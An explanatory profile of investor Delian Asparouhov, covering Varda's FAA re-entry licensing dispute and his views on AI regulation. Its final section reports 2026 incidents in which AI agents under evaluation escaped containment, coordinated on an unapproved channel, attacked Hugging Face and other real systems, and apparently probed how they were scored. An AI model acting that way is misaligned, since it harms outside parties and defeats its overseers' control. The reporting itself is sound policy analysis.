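# Delian Asparouhov on AI risk, regulation and competition with China

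## Who Delian Asparouhov is and the argument over AI he entered

Delian Asparouhov is a Bulgarian technology investor and entrepreneur who works in the United States. He is a partner at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel and two colleagues started in 2005. He is also president and co-founder of Varda Space Industries, which processes drugs in orbit and brings them back to Earth. Founders Fund credits him with co-creating the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors and founders together with members of Congress and officials. He posts on X as @zebulgar.

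Asparouhov's career includes no AI research, but his views on AI matter because he is an investor and helps choose who meets whom in Washington. Building advanced AI takes enormous sums. *AI populism's safety problem*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that OpenAI closed a single funding round of $122 billion in spring 2026. Investors decide who gets such sums, and they tend to have opinions about which rules would get in the way. After the Forum's March 2026 gathering in Washington, Transformer noted that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was absent.

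### Career

Asparouhov interned at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory as a high-school student and later studied computer science at MIT. His wish to start a company came from a 2012 internship at Square, the payments firm, according to *Varda*, a company study by Yung, Kim and Haider that the investment firm Contrary updated in January 2026. He won a Thiel Fellowship, a grant for young people who leave university to build something, and dropped out to run a healthcare start-up called Nightingale. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator accepted Nightingale in the summer of 2014, and the company received an initial $600,000. Revenue then stalled at about $15,000 a month, no one would fund the next round, and he quit.

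NFX's *Investing Profile*, which he probably filled in himself, lists Nightingale from 2013 to 2016, followed by time at the online merchandise company Teespring. In 2017 he joined the venture firm Khosla Ventures as chief of staff to the investor Keith Rabois, and he became a principal (a rank below partner) the next year. Rabois left for Founders Fund in 2019, and Asparouhov followed him.

He almost certainly became a partner there in 2023, though Yung and colleagues give the date as March 2019. NFX lists him as a principal until 2023, and a June 2023 profile in The Information called him a "newly minted" partner. The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast's *Episode 12 with Delian Asparouhov*, from after he had started Varda, also introduced him as a principal.

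Varda grew out of Asparouhov's work as an investor. At Khosla he had backed Akash Systems, a maker of satellite parts, and had seen how far SpaceX's cheaper launches were cutting the cost of working in space. At Founders Fund he looked for a company that would manufacture in orbit, but "there wasn't really anybody working on doing it the right way", he said in *Is the Future of Production Among the Stars?*, an August 2023 interview with The Recursive. So he recruited Will Bruey, a former SpaceX engineer who had worked on the Dragon capsule, to start one with him. Bruey became chief executive, and they incorporated Varda in November 2020. Founders Fund incubated the company and co-led its first $9 million round within a month. Asparouhov kept his job at the fund, so he has since been both an executive of Varda and a member of a firm that owns part of it.

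Asparouhov wanted a capsule in orbit within two and a half years, though The Information thought five to ten was more reasonable. Shortly before the first launch, he said, "You're not going to actually know until you go do the damn thing." That capsule, W-1, went up in June 2023, roughly on his schedule, but came down only in February 2024, after a long wait for a re-entry licence.

### How Varda makes a drug in orbit

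Most drugs leave the factory as crystals, and the same molecule can often pack into several crystal forms, called polymorphs. The form affects how well the drug dissolves and how long it keeps. On Earth, gravity disturbs the packing. Warm liquid rises and cool liquid sinks, which stirs the solution unpredictably, and growing crystals settle against the vessel walls. In orbit, the capsule and everything inside it fall together, so both effects nearly vanish. Molecules then reach the crystal by diffusion, which is slower and more even. Fitzpatrick (2026), in *New mission will test making cancer drugs in space*, points to a long history of fruitful experiments of this kind, many of them on the International Space Station. Varda's approach is new because it uses a small uncrewed spacecraft that returns to Earth by itself.

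The spacecraft has three parts: a satellite "bus" for power, steering and communications; a chemistry module; and a capsule with a heat shield. It launches on a SpaceX Falcon 9 alongside other customers' satellites. In orbit, according to Varda, the equipment heats, mixes and cools the ingredient. The bus then slows the vehicle until it drops out of orbit, releases the capsule and burns up. The capsule enters the atmosphere at around 25 times the speed of sound and decelerates at up to 12 g, enough to kill a person. The outer layer of the shield wears away and carries off the heat. W-1 landed in the Utah desert, and Varda has since brought capsules down at the Koonibba Test Range in South Australia.

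On W-1, the module spent 27 hours melting and cooling ritonavir, an HIV drug, and turned a little of it from one crystal form (Form II) into a slightly less stable one (Form III). Varda's laboratory partner, Improved Pharma (2024), tested the samples after landing and confirmed the new form. Control vials of ritonavir came back unchanged, so the crystals can survive the flight. Yung and colleagues caution that chemists can already make Form III on the ground, and that no one has yet shown that a drug made in orbit works better in patients.

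Cost is the other difficulty. Yung and colleagues put an early mission at about $12 million and say that most small-molecule ingredients sell for between $10 and $1,000 a kilogram. At those prices, even the larger 100-kilogram capsule Varda has planned could bring back at most $100,000 worth of an ordinary drug. Varda therefore looks to expensive medicines, and it may not need to bring back much. Its chief strategy officer, Michael Reilly, told Fitzpatrick that the company can make "seed quantities" in space, which a plant on Earth would use to grow more of the same crystal. Scientific American's *This startup wants to make drugs in orbit*, about Varda's partnership with the biotech company United Therapeutics, also singles out the large up-front cost.

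The latest test of the idea is W-7, which launched in October 2026 carrying PROTACs, a class of large molecules that can treat some cancers but dissolve poorly. It landed in early December (SatNews, *Southern Launch and Varda Space Industries Return W-7 Capsule to South Australia*, 2026). Varda had not yet examined the results when Bruey spoke to Gorman for *Varda's Prescription for Growth, From CEO Will Bruey* (2026). The landing was the company's fifth re-entry of the year and its third in 30 days.

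Varda is doing well as a spacecraft operator, but its medicines are further off. Bruey expects monthly flights in 2028 and the first animal studies in 2028 or 2029. In January 2026, Yung and colleagues still listed monthly flights for 2026 and clinical trials for 2027. Bruey does not blame the Food and Drug Administration for the pace, telling Gorman, "We're the ones that are holding up the show." Investors have stayed patient. *Varda Raises $251M Series D* (Feldscher, 2026) reports a September round that included Founders Fund and valued Varda at $1.6 billion. National security customers also pay to test equipment on the same capsules.

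### The two camps of 2023

In 2023, the year of Varda's first launch, a specialists' argument about AI reached the newspapers and Congress. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The investor Marc Andreessen responded to these concerns in October with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

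People on one side worried about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They reasoned that no one knows how to ensure that a system more capable than its makers does what they intend, that companies were racing to build one anyway, and that a failure might leave no one able to correct it. Their opponents mockingly called them "doomers", meaning people who think the risk is serious, and "decels", short for "decelerationists", meaning people who want AI development slowed. People use the names interchangeably, but they shouldn't, because the laboratory heads who signed the May statement warned of the risk and still went on building as fast as they could. "Doomer" has also lost some of its sting. Transformer, which takes existential risk seriously, cheerfully applied it to Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026.

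The opposing side included effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology, above all AI, developed as fast as possible. Techno-optimism is the broader, older view that new technology is the main source of human progress and that governments should rarely restrict it. This side argued that delay also harms people, because cures and wealth arrive late or never, and that an American slowdown would mostly give the lead to less scrupulous countries.

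Investors in the same circles often use the label "American dynamism" for companies in defence, space, energy and manufacturing that serve the US national interest. Varda fits it very well. The label implies a view about what to fund but not about AI risk, since an investor can put money into rockets and drone factories and still think that AI might kill everyone.

Much of the dispute is about whether people can find AI's dangers by trial and error and fix them as they go. Asparouhov's remark about doing the damn thing expresses the builder's instinct well, though he was talking about a space capsule, which Varda can replace if it fails. Those who fear existential risk doubt that people will always get a second attempt with AI.

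In October 2024 his employer, Founders Fund, held an invitation-only conference called "Hereticon: Apocalypse Ball" and suggested to guests that anyone not out to destroy the world might not be "trying hard enough", according to the *Founders Fund* page of Kris Yotam's wiki. The event suggests that the firm likes to provoke, but it is very little evidence of what any one partner believes.

### What Founders Fund owns

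Founders Fund managed roughly $17 billion in 2025. Its great success is SpaceX, where it was the first institutional investor. Its gain there since 2008 had passed $19.5 billion, according to a report from The Information quoted on Kris Yotam's wiki. The SpaceX stake is now partly a bet on AI, as SpaceX and Tesla were in merger talks amid a push into AI and chips, according to a December 2026 SatNews report. In defence, the firm helped create Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, and the weapons maker Anduril. Its $1 billion investment in Anduril in 2025 is its largest ever.

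The firm has also invested in AI laboratories and their suppliers. It was an early backer of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In December 2024 it led a $600 million round for Crusoe, which builds data centres and works closely with OpenAI. Asparouhov told The Recursive in August 2023 that "we led a round for OpenAI". In April 2023 TechCrunch, citing an unnamed source, had reported that Founders Fund was one of several venture firms buying OpenAI shares. That report supports his claim that the firm invested but does not confirm that it led a round. Anthropic named Founders Fund as a co-leader of the $30 billion round it announced in February 2026. None of these accounts gives the size of the firm's stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

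Venture partners normally take a share of their funds' profits, so Asparouhov very likely gains when these companies grow, and a law that made large AI models slower or more expensive to build would cost his firm money. It is harder to infer a particular opinion from that interest, because OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed publicly about regulation and Founders Fund has backed both. He also doesn't run the firm. As of April 2025 its directors were Thiel, Napoleon Ta and Trae Stephens, each of whom could veto deals above $10 million. Trusted Insight credits Asparouhov himself with deals including Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, and the digital-health company Sword Health. His biggest personal financial interest is probably Varda, which depends far more on spaceflight regulators and the Pentagon than on AI law.

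### Where his statements come from

Asparouhov has set out his views in short posts on X, talk-show appearances and press interviews, which are not equally good evidence. A post gives his exact words and a date. For example, Yung and colleagues reproduce one from 2020 about how favourable the funding climate was for space companies that need a lot of capital, which helps explain why he started Varda when he did. But posts usually leave out his reasoning, and on X it can be hard to tell a considered opinion from a joke.

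TBPN, a daily technology talk show where he is a regular guest, is the better source for his reasoning. TBPN Digest's *Varda Space Industries*, a machine-made index, lists 22 interviews between February 2025 and March 2026, and 16 of the headings name him. The topics include defence budgets, venture funding, plane crashes and the Moon. Three of the 22 headings mention AI. One is about the profit margins of AI companies, one about executive orders he expected from President Trump, and one about a health start-up that uses AI for paperwork. None mentions existential risk, though a heading can miss most of what a guest said. The digest's summaries are also machine-written, so they are useful for finding a recording but can't be quoted as his words.

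OpenAI bought TBPN in spring 2026, reportedly for the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. The show's staff now answer to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and Transformer doubted that the show could stay editorially independent. All the indexed interviews predate the sale. If Asparouhov discusses AI on TBPN from now on, the show's owner will be a company in which his firm has invested.

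A reporter interviewing Asparouhov can ask about things he would not have raised himself, but transcribing and editing his answers can introduce errors. The Recursive interview quotes him as looking forward to the "first ever part for 50 or more re-entry licenses". He almost certainly said "Part 450", the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for licensing rocket launches and returns from orbit.

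## Varda's re-entry licence and his complaints about slow regulators

Varda's first capsule, W-1, finished its drug experiment within weeks of launch, then stayed in orbit for months because Varda had no licence to bring it down. Asparouhov, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Air Force all explained the delay to reporters at the time, but their accounts don't quite match.

### How a company gets permission to land

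A company needs an FAA licence to bring a spacecraft down in the United States, and an American company needs one to do so anywhere in the world. The current rules for these licences, known as Part 450, took effect in March 2021. They are largely "performance-based", meaning the FAA sets the level of safety and the company chooses how to show that its spacecraft meets it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) describes the licensing procedure. Before applying, a company must talk to the FAA so that they can agree on what the licence will cover and what evidence the FAA will accept. These talks don't count towards any deadline. Once the FAA accepts the application as complete enough to review, it has 180 days by law to approve or deny it, but it can pause the count while it waits for missing information. Officials check the danger to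 the public, the contents of the spacecraft, the company's insurance and the effect on the environment. They also consult the Pentagon and the State Department about national security and foreign policy.

The 180 days can be a small part of the time it takes to get a licence. Bruey, Varda's chief executive, told O'Callaghan that the company spent two and a half years building its spacecraft and almost as long getting the licence. O'Callaghan was writing about licensing delays for the magazine Aerospace America in the winter of 2024–25.

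Varda also needs a landing site and closed airspace above it. It chose the Utah Test and Training Range, a stretch of desert that the Air Force runs, where the capsule's landing had to fit around military work. Before the FAA can issue a licence, the company must work out how much airspace to close and for how long, and sign an agreement with the agency's air traffic organisation. Harris (2023), in *The Space-Based Drug Factory That Can’t Come Home*, quotes Asparouhov as saying that this is hard to arrange because everyone has to be ready for a narrow re-entry window, whereas a launch can slip by an hour or a day.

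The safety review comes down to arithmetic. The company lists the ways a re-entry could go wrong, multiplies the probability of each by the number of people it would kill or seriously injure on average, and adds up the results to get the "expected casualties". For instance, a fault that happens once in 100 flights and would hurt 0.005 people on average adds 0.01 × 0.005, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. These are the main limits in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the government's online copy of the rule:

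| Who is at risk | Limit for each re-entry |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole, apart from people in aircraft | 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties (1 in 10,000) |
| Any one member of the public | 1 × 10⁻⁶ probability of becoming a casualty (1 in a million) |
| Staff of neighbouring operations, as a group | 2 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties |
| Any one of those staff | 1 × 10⁻⁵ probability of becoming a casualty |
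| Aircraft | 1 × 10⁻⁶ probability of a hit by dangerous debris |

Harris puts W-1's risk to the public at one expected casualty per 14,600 flights, roughly two-thirds of what the rule allows. The limit applies to each re-entry separately, so it doesn't cap the total risk, which rises with the number of flights. Twelve such landings a year, the rate Bruey hopes to reach in 2028, would carry a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,200.

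Calculating such a figure requires a lot of detail. The most dangerous failures come early in the descent, when the braking rocket could push the capsule the wrong way. Harris obtained Varda's safety analysis for its second mission, which the company also meant to land in Utah, and found a map of possible impact points from northern Mexico through California to near Las Vegas. In an op-ed for Payload in the autumn of 2024, *Standardized Launch, Reentry Regs Will Support a Growing Industry*, Bruey explained that the analysis covers every material on the spacecraft as well as the roofs and crowds beneath it. Through this work he learned, for example, that about a fifth of the roofs in Idaho are wooden and that the rapper Ja Rule played in Pocatello on 7 July 2023.

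An older FAA rule for re-entries, Part 435, which CustomsMobile's *Acceptable reusable launch vehicle risk* reproduces, had the same two casualty limits for the public. Part 450 changed how a company proves that it meets them, and Varda was the first to try the new approach for a re-entry.

### Eight months in orbit

Varda launched W-1 on 12 June 2023 without a re-entry licence. Bruey told O'Callaghan that no law or regulation forbade this, and the FAA certainly knew. According to SpaceNews (2024), Kelvin Coleman, who ran the FAA's space office, later said the agency had let Varda launch "at risk" because the company had a tight schedule. Varda replied that it had "formal, written permission".

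The plan depended on a single landing site. The FAA's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Reentry, Landing, and Recovery Operations* (2023) came out in March, less than three months before launch. According to SpaceNews, the assessment covered military ranges in five states, and only the Utah range and the neighbouring Dugway Proving Ground met all the requirements. It ruled out foreign sites because the agreements would take too long.

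Varda had hoped to land its capsule in mid-July, but by late July it was still waiting for a licence and aiming for the first half of August. Asparouhov was friendly about the delay. Foust (2023), in *Varda waiting on FAA license to return space manufacturing capsule*, quotes him as saying that "Part 450 is a new regulatory regime that obviously comes with challenges" and that Varda was "excited to hopefully help set the standard" for re-entries. He added that for a start-up, "delaying day by day burns capital day by day". Others in the industry were less patient, and complained at a congressional hearing that month about how long Part 450 licences were taking.

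Varda also missed its next target dates for re-entry, 5 and 7 September. The Air Force refused to let Varda use the Utah range "due to the overall safety, risk and impact analysis". Payload's *USAF and FAA Deny Varda Reentry and Recovery Permission* attributes that statement to the FAA, but Behind the Black's *Federal government continues to block the return of Varda’s commercial capsule* quotes the original TechCrunch report, in which an Air Force spokesperson made it. On 6 September the FAA denied the licence, which Varda could not get without the range. The FAA told Harris that Varda "did not demonstrate compliance with the regulatory requirements" and, among other failings, had no authorised landing location.

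Varda asked the FAA to reconsider on 8 September. On 12 October Varda told the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses its radio link, that the Utah range had now suggested a landing in January. Eight days later the FAA told Harris that it could not start reconsidering because Varda still had not submitted a revised application.

Asparouhov made his sharpest criticisms that month. He told Harris it was "unquestionable that we meet the regulatory requirements" and added, "We just need a more responsive agency from the FAA." Even then, he attributed the slowness partly to the FAA's funding and staffing but mainly to inexperience, describing a coordination problem "amongst three different groups that had not worked through this operation ...". He told Ars Technica much the same, in remarks that Gizmodo's *Startup Wants to Land Space Drugs Factory in Australia* repeats. Quartz reports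 that he saw the range's calendar as a separate obstacle, since national security has priority there.

Asparouhov was probably right about the casualty risk. W-1's figure was within the limit, and the FAA's public explanation mentioned no breach. But a company can meet the limit and still have no legal place to land. He also played down safety too much. *In-space manufacturing company Varda plans to land its reentry capsules in Australia* (Howell, 2023) reports him as saying that neither the FAA nor the Air Force had expressed concerns about safety, which is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's statement in September.

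The FAA issued the licence on 14 February 2024, and W-1 landed a week later. The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) allowed one re-entry, to Utah only. It required Varda to carry $10 million of liability insurance and to have an archaeological monitor present when it collected the capsule. Asparouhov had softened his criticism by then. In Gizmodo's *After Months of Being Stuck in Orbit, Space Drugs Are Finally Coming* (2024), he admitted that things had not gone as smoothly as either side expected, but said the FAA had "done their duty to ensure that it was a safe operation". He still blamed poor coordination and wanted it to be clearer which agency was responsible for what.

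### What changed after W-1

Two months later, in a notice of 17 April, *Launch of a Reentry Vehicle as a Payload* (2024), the FAA announced that it would generally no longer let operators launch a re-entry vehicle before they had a re-entry licence, as Varda had done. Most satellites burn up when they fall out of orbit, but a capsule with a heat shield will almost certainly reach the ground. If it comes down at random, no one can steer it to an empty area or clear aircraft out of the way. Once it is in orbit, the operator may also lack the fuel or power to try something else.

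The FAA based this policy on an existing provision that requires a payload's owner to already hold all the licences it needs. The agency could probably have used the same provision to stop W-1's launch in 2023, so the launch was lawful largely because the agency chose to allow it.

In October 2023 Varda agreed to use a second landing site, the Koonibba Test Range in South Australia. Asparouhov told Harris that fewer people live nearby and fewer airliners pass overhead. Austrade's *Space manufacturer picks Australia for payload returns* records landings there in February and May 2025. That September Varda and the range's operator, Southern Launch, announced plans for 20 more by 2028, according to the South Australian Space Industry Centre. Using the range made scheduling easier, but Varda still needs permission from both the FAA and the Australian regulator to land there.

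On 18 June 2025 the FAA expanded Varda's licence to allow unlimited returns of its W-series capsules, according to AIAA's *FAA Approves Varda Space for Unlimited Reentries* (2025). The licence expires in 2029, and Space Daily reports that Varda does not have to submit a new safety methodology for each flight. The FAA told Congress in a Department of Transportation statement (2024) that it had designed Part 450 so that one licence could cover several vehicle designs, missions and landing sites. The rule caused a lot of trouble for W-1, but it has probably saved Varda time since, now that the company lands several capsules a year.

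Varda's chief executive, Bruey, still wanted changes. He told O'Callaghan that "the regulations are 100% throttling humanity's expansion into the cosmos", which is much harsher than anything Asparouhov said about the FAA during the W-1 dispute. His op-ed was more constructive. In it he called the long waits "understandable" and proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology approve one standard population map, so that companies would not each have to make their own and FAA analysts would not have to check every one. The map could include a safety margin, "like assuming a Ja Rule concert every night". Bruey compared this to a speed limit, which a traffic officer can enforce without working out each driver's chance of hitting someone. The proposal is sensible because it would cut repeated work without changing the casualty limit.

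In July 2026 the FAA proposed a rule that would let it waive some environmental requirements for space licences (FAA, *LIFTOFF*, 2026), but this would not have helped W-1 get a landing range.

Asparouhov may have been making a broader case against regulation by 2025. TBPN Digest's *Eastern Europe is the new tech frontier* (2025), a machine-written summary of a July interview, reports that he described a French founder who closed a profitable robotics business because labour law made it impossible to lay off 30% of the staff. He also reportedly described an Eastern European founder who expected to finish a building in under a month, when it would take six to eight months in America. Without a recording to confirm them, these stories are weak evidence of his views. Even if the summary is accurate, they are second-hand anecdotes about employment and building rules, which are very different from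 rules on where a capsule may land.

### Where the delay came from

W-1 came down about seven months later than Varda had first hoped. About seven weeks of that delay had passed by early September, and the new rule probably explains most of those weeks. Wayne Monteith, who led the FAA's space office when Part 450 came in, told O'Callaghan that its introduction had gone "not well", that the agency had too little time to consult companies, and that it was still unclear what would satisfy some requirements. An FAA advisory committee's report, *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report*, includes "opaque and lengthy reapplication processes" in its list of faults. No one knows how much faster the old rules would have been for Varda, and Asparouhov declined to say when SpaceNews interviewed him.

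Inversion, another Californian start-up, received its Part 450 re-entry licence in October 2024. Its chief executive, Justin Fiaschetti, told O'Callaghan that the process was "pretty smooth" because the company had started about 18 months ahead. Inversion also had an easier task than Varda. The FAA had already licensed Varda when it decided on Inversion's application, and Inversion did not need a slot in Utah because it planned to splash down off California.

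The remaining five and a half months, about three-quarters of the delay, came mostly from the landing range and the difficulty of getting everyone to agree on a date. By mid-October the range had no openings before January, so W-1 could not have landed that year even if the FAA had decided instantly. Varda had also not yet filed its revised application, though it may not have been able to file a useful one without a landing date. Asparouhov's diagnosis of poor coordination is therefore well supported. His point about staffing is fair in general: George Nield, another former head of the space office, told O'Callaghan that only a little over 100 of the FAA's roughly 40,000 people work on space. There is less evidence that understaffing delayed W-1, since by October the FAA was waiting for Varda.

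Varda probably lost no time by launching W-1 before it had a re-entry licence. If it had kept the spacecraft on the ground until the licence came through in February 2024, it would have had to find room on a later rocket, and the drug would have come back later still. But launching first put the public at some risk. If W-1 had failed while waiting in orbit, it would eventually have fallen somewhere nobody had chosen, and its heat shield would have kept it from burning up on the way down. According to Gizmodo, Varda had designed the spacecraft to last up to a year in orbit, and it came down after a little over eight months.

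## What he has said about AI risk and AI regulation

Asparouhov argued with the FAA in public and in detail, but he has said much less about AI. He has made no well-known statement about doomers, decels, effective altruism (a charitable movement that funds much of the work on AI risk), OpenAI's firing of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, or SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. He posts often on X, though, and may have joked about any of them there. His remarks about AI are mostly about money. His clearest remarks about danger concern rockets and satellites, and include an argument that people also make about AI.

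### Exploding rockets and crowded orbits

In August 2023, five months after the open letter asking for a pause in AI training, Asparouhov spoke to the journalist Eric Newcomer for almost an hour in *Spaceman Explains to Earthman How Things Work (with Delian Asparouhov)* (2023), and AI risk didn't come up. The closest they got was when Newcomer read out a recent post in which Asparouhov pitied anyone who has to get up and work on business software while others land rockets, make superconductors and breathe "life into silicon". The post was a joke, and an X user called Roon had replied by asking how he really felt about corporate cards, a dig at his investment in Ramp. When Newcomer asked whether Founders Fund was giving up on software, Asparouhov turned serious and said the post only reflected what he personally likes to work on. He evidently finds AI thrilling, but that doesn't show what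 he thinks about its risks, because many people who are afraid of AI find it thrilling too.

Asparouhov defended SpaceX's approach to developing Starship, its large rocket, which had blown up on its first full test flight that April. He called The New York Times "clueless" for treating the flight as a failure. He said SpaceX learns by flying early, while others spend decades trying to design the perfect rocket on paper: "To get to safe, you have to start unsafe." But he also pointed out that Starship was still in development and that nobody was aboard or anywhere near it. He thought the loss of a Space Shuttle was a different matter, because the Shuttle was supposed to be safe already. His case for learning from failure therefore assumes that early failures won't hurt anyone.

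Newcomer also asked whether orbit was filling up with satellites. Asparouhov replied that this was a problem to manage and not "this existential thing where humanity is totally screwed". Thin air at low altitudes drags dead satellites down, so low orbits partly clear themselves, but very high ones do not. He wanted a rule that anyone launching a satellite must either bring it down or set money aside for whoever does, with a regulator checking that the clean-up happened. So he supports regulation where one company's business leaves a hazard for everybody else. That principle could easily cover AI, but he was talking only about satellites.

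Asparouhov said little about AI policy in 2023. That may be because his only political donations at the time were to Varda's political action committee, which backed the company's own priorities, such as re-entry and hypersonic testing.

### The July 2025 summit

On 23 July 2025 President Trump spoke at an AI summit in Washington hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum and the All-In podcast, whose co-host David Sacks was then the White House's adviser on AI. Asparouhov co-created the Forum, and TBPN Digest's *Delian Asparouhov* lists interviews about its gatherings in April 2025 and January 2026. According to TBPN Digest, he said a week before the summit that he was co-hosting it, but his own role is less certain because the summary is machine-written and could easily be wrong about whether he or the Forum was the co-host.

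Trump signed three executive orders there. One directed federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and their power equipment. Another set up a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directed agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality".

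The permitting order is the closest to Asparouhov's own complaints about slow government. The order on "woke AI" sets conditions on AI companies that sell to the government, so the summit wasn't only about removing rules. None of the three orders dealt with the danger of losing control of AI, but the administration's AI Action Plan, released the same day, called for research on controlling AI systems and for testing whether the most advanced models threaten national security.

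Asparouhov reportedly presented the event as being about factories, energy, robots and jobs. He expected both parties to keep supporting AI, and named the California congressman Ted Lieu among the Democrats who would appear. Lieu had signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, so a politician can support the American AI industry while worrying about its consequences.

In the same interview, Asparouhov discussed regulation of AI companies only in relation to takeovers. Large firms had been hiring the founders of start-ups and leaving the rest of each company behind, which let them avoid a merger review. He reportedly expected the Federal Trade Commission to stop this, and thought that Google's deal with the coding start-up Windsurf had treated the remaining staff badly. The only harm he reportedly saw in AI models themselves was that freely downloadable Chinese models can carry Beijing's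 censorship abroad.

### Who pays for AI

Three weeks after the summit, Asparouhov returned to TBPN to discuss AI's finances. He had seen figures in a group chat that he thought were roughly right, according to TBPN Digest's *Delian Asparouhov on AI gross margins, private credit replacing IPOs* (2025). The figures were that for every dollar a user pays for an AI application, the application's maker pays $5 to the company that built the underlying model, which pays $7 to a cloud provider, which pays $13 to a chip maker.

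| Business | Takes in | Pays to the next | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application maker | $1 | $5 | $4 |
| Model developer | $5 | $7 | $2 |
| Cloud provider | $7 | $13 | $6 |

On these figures, investors and other lines of business cover $12 of every $13 that reaches the chip maker. The real position was probably less bad, because a cloud provider uses its chips for several years, and comparing their whole price with one year's income is misleading. The figures may also have been out of date for some companies. The next day Asparouhov debated Everett Randle, a former colleague who had moved to the venture firm Kleiner Perkins. TBPN Digest's *Founders Fund alumni clash live* (2025) lists among the main points that Anthropic's gross margin had turned positive, but does not make clear which of the two said so.

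Asparouhov reportedly saw a large drop in the cost of running models as the one way out for the application makers. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently cut the cost of running reasoning models about twentyfold, and he pointed out that nothing in a physical industry gets cheaper that fast. He was hopeful about further cuts but thought everyone was counting on them as a bailout.

He also compared AI with earlier building booms. Investment in AI had reached about 1.3% of GDP, compared with 1.2% for fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s and close to 9% for the railways a century before. He thought the AI boom would be sturdier than the fibre one because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could pay for it with profits from other businesses. That advantage has since shrunk. The Next Web reported that the spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow by October 2026. According to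 figures in Fortune that month, the four largest spenders planned up to $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, more than 2% of US GDP.

Asparouhov said other people make a much bolder forecast, that investment could reach 50% of GDP if AI keeps improving as its developers add computing power. He reportedly named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's, as members of this "fast takeoff" camp. Nadella is an odd choice, because in February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he would judge AI by its effect on economic growth, and he was scornful of companies that announce they have reached human-level AI.

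All this suggests that in August 2025 Asparouhov saw AI as a very large infrastructure boom and had not accepted that it would soon outstrip people. The evidence is thin, though, and his figures don't settle the matter. Profit margins depend heavily on competition, so a product can change the world and still earn its sellers little money, as airlines have found. Fears about AI don't depend on explosive growth either, because an AI system could escape its makers' control while the company that built it was still losing money.

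### Would Varda's experience apply to an AI law?

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. According to Fortune (2024), one worry behind the bill was that people might use such models to attack critical infrastructure. Fortune listed the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the bill's supporters and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator among its critics. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) credits the bill with starting a wider debate about what government, especially state government, should do about AI. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed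 it in September 2024.

SB 1047 would not have caused the kind of trouble Varda had with W-1. Varda needed permission to land, but under SB 1047 a developer would have written its own plan and released its model without asking anyone. Officials could not have held up a model just by being slow, though the attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law.

A more serious worry is that SB 1047's vagueness, like Part 450's, could have left companies unsure how to comply. The bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, and they would have had good reason to ask what a court would count as reasonable. They might have had even less clarity than Varda, which at least had a numerical limit to meet, because there is no agreed method for calculating the chance that an AI model helps to kill people.

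AI companies object to fifty states each writing their own AI law, much as Asparouhov objected to poor coordination between agencies. Their objection is a good argument for a single national law, which could still be strict. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. California later passed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and makes large developers publish their safety plans. President Trump has issued an order discouraging state regulation of AI. Wiener called the order "outrageous" and said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

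### When the test is not contained

In 2026, several AI systems did damage outside the companies that were testing them. That is the best reply to the many optimists who would apply Asparouhov's argument about Starship to AI.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been talking on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic described four break-ins by its models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems they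 were attacking were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

SpaceX kept people well away from Starship. The AI companies wrongly thought they had taken similar precautions. The incidents also weaken the case for leaving safety to developers, since some of the best-resourced developers in the world made these mistakes.

An optimist can fairly answer that the companies are learning. The agents weren't trying to seize power. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Nobody is known to have died, and the companies changed their practices. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days in September after one of them gained limited internet access, and now trains them without a live connection.

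This is a strong answer for the 2026 incidents, but it assumes that future failures will be as easy to survive. More capable systems could do far more harm in a single failure. Learning from failures also requires hearing about them promptly. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not find out until September, the magazine Information Age reported.

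The Trump administration has become more cautious too. At the summit in July 2025 it talked mostly about winning the AI race. On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI. In early December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits. Founders Fund has invested in three of the six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX.

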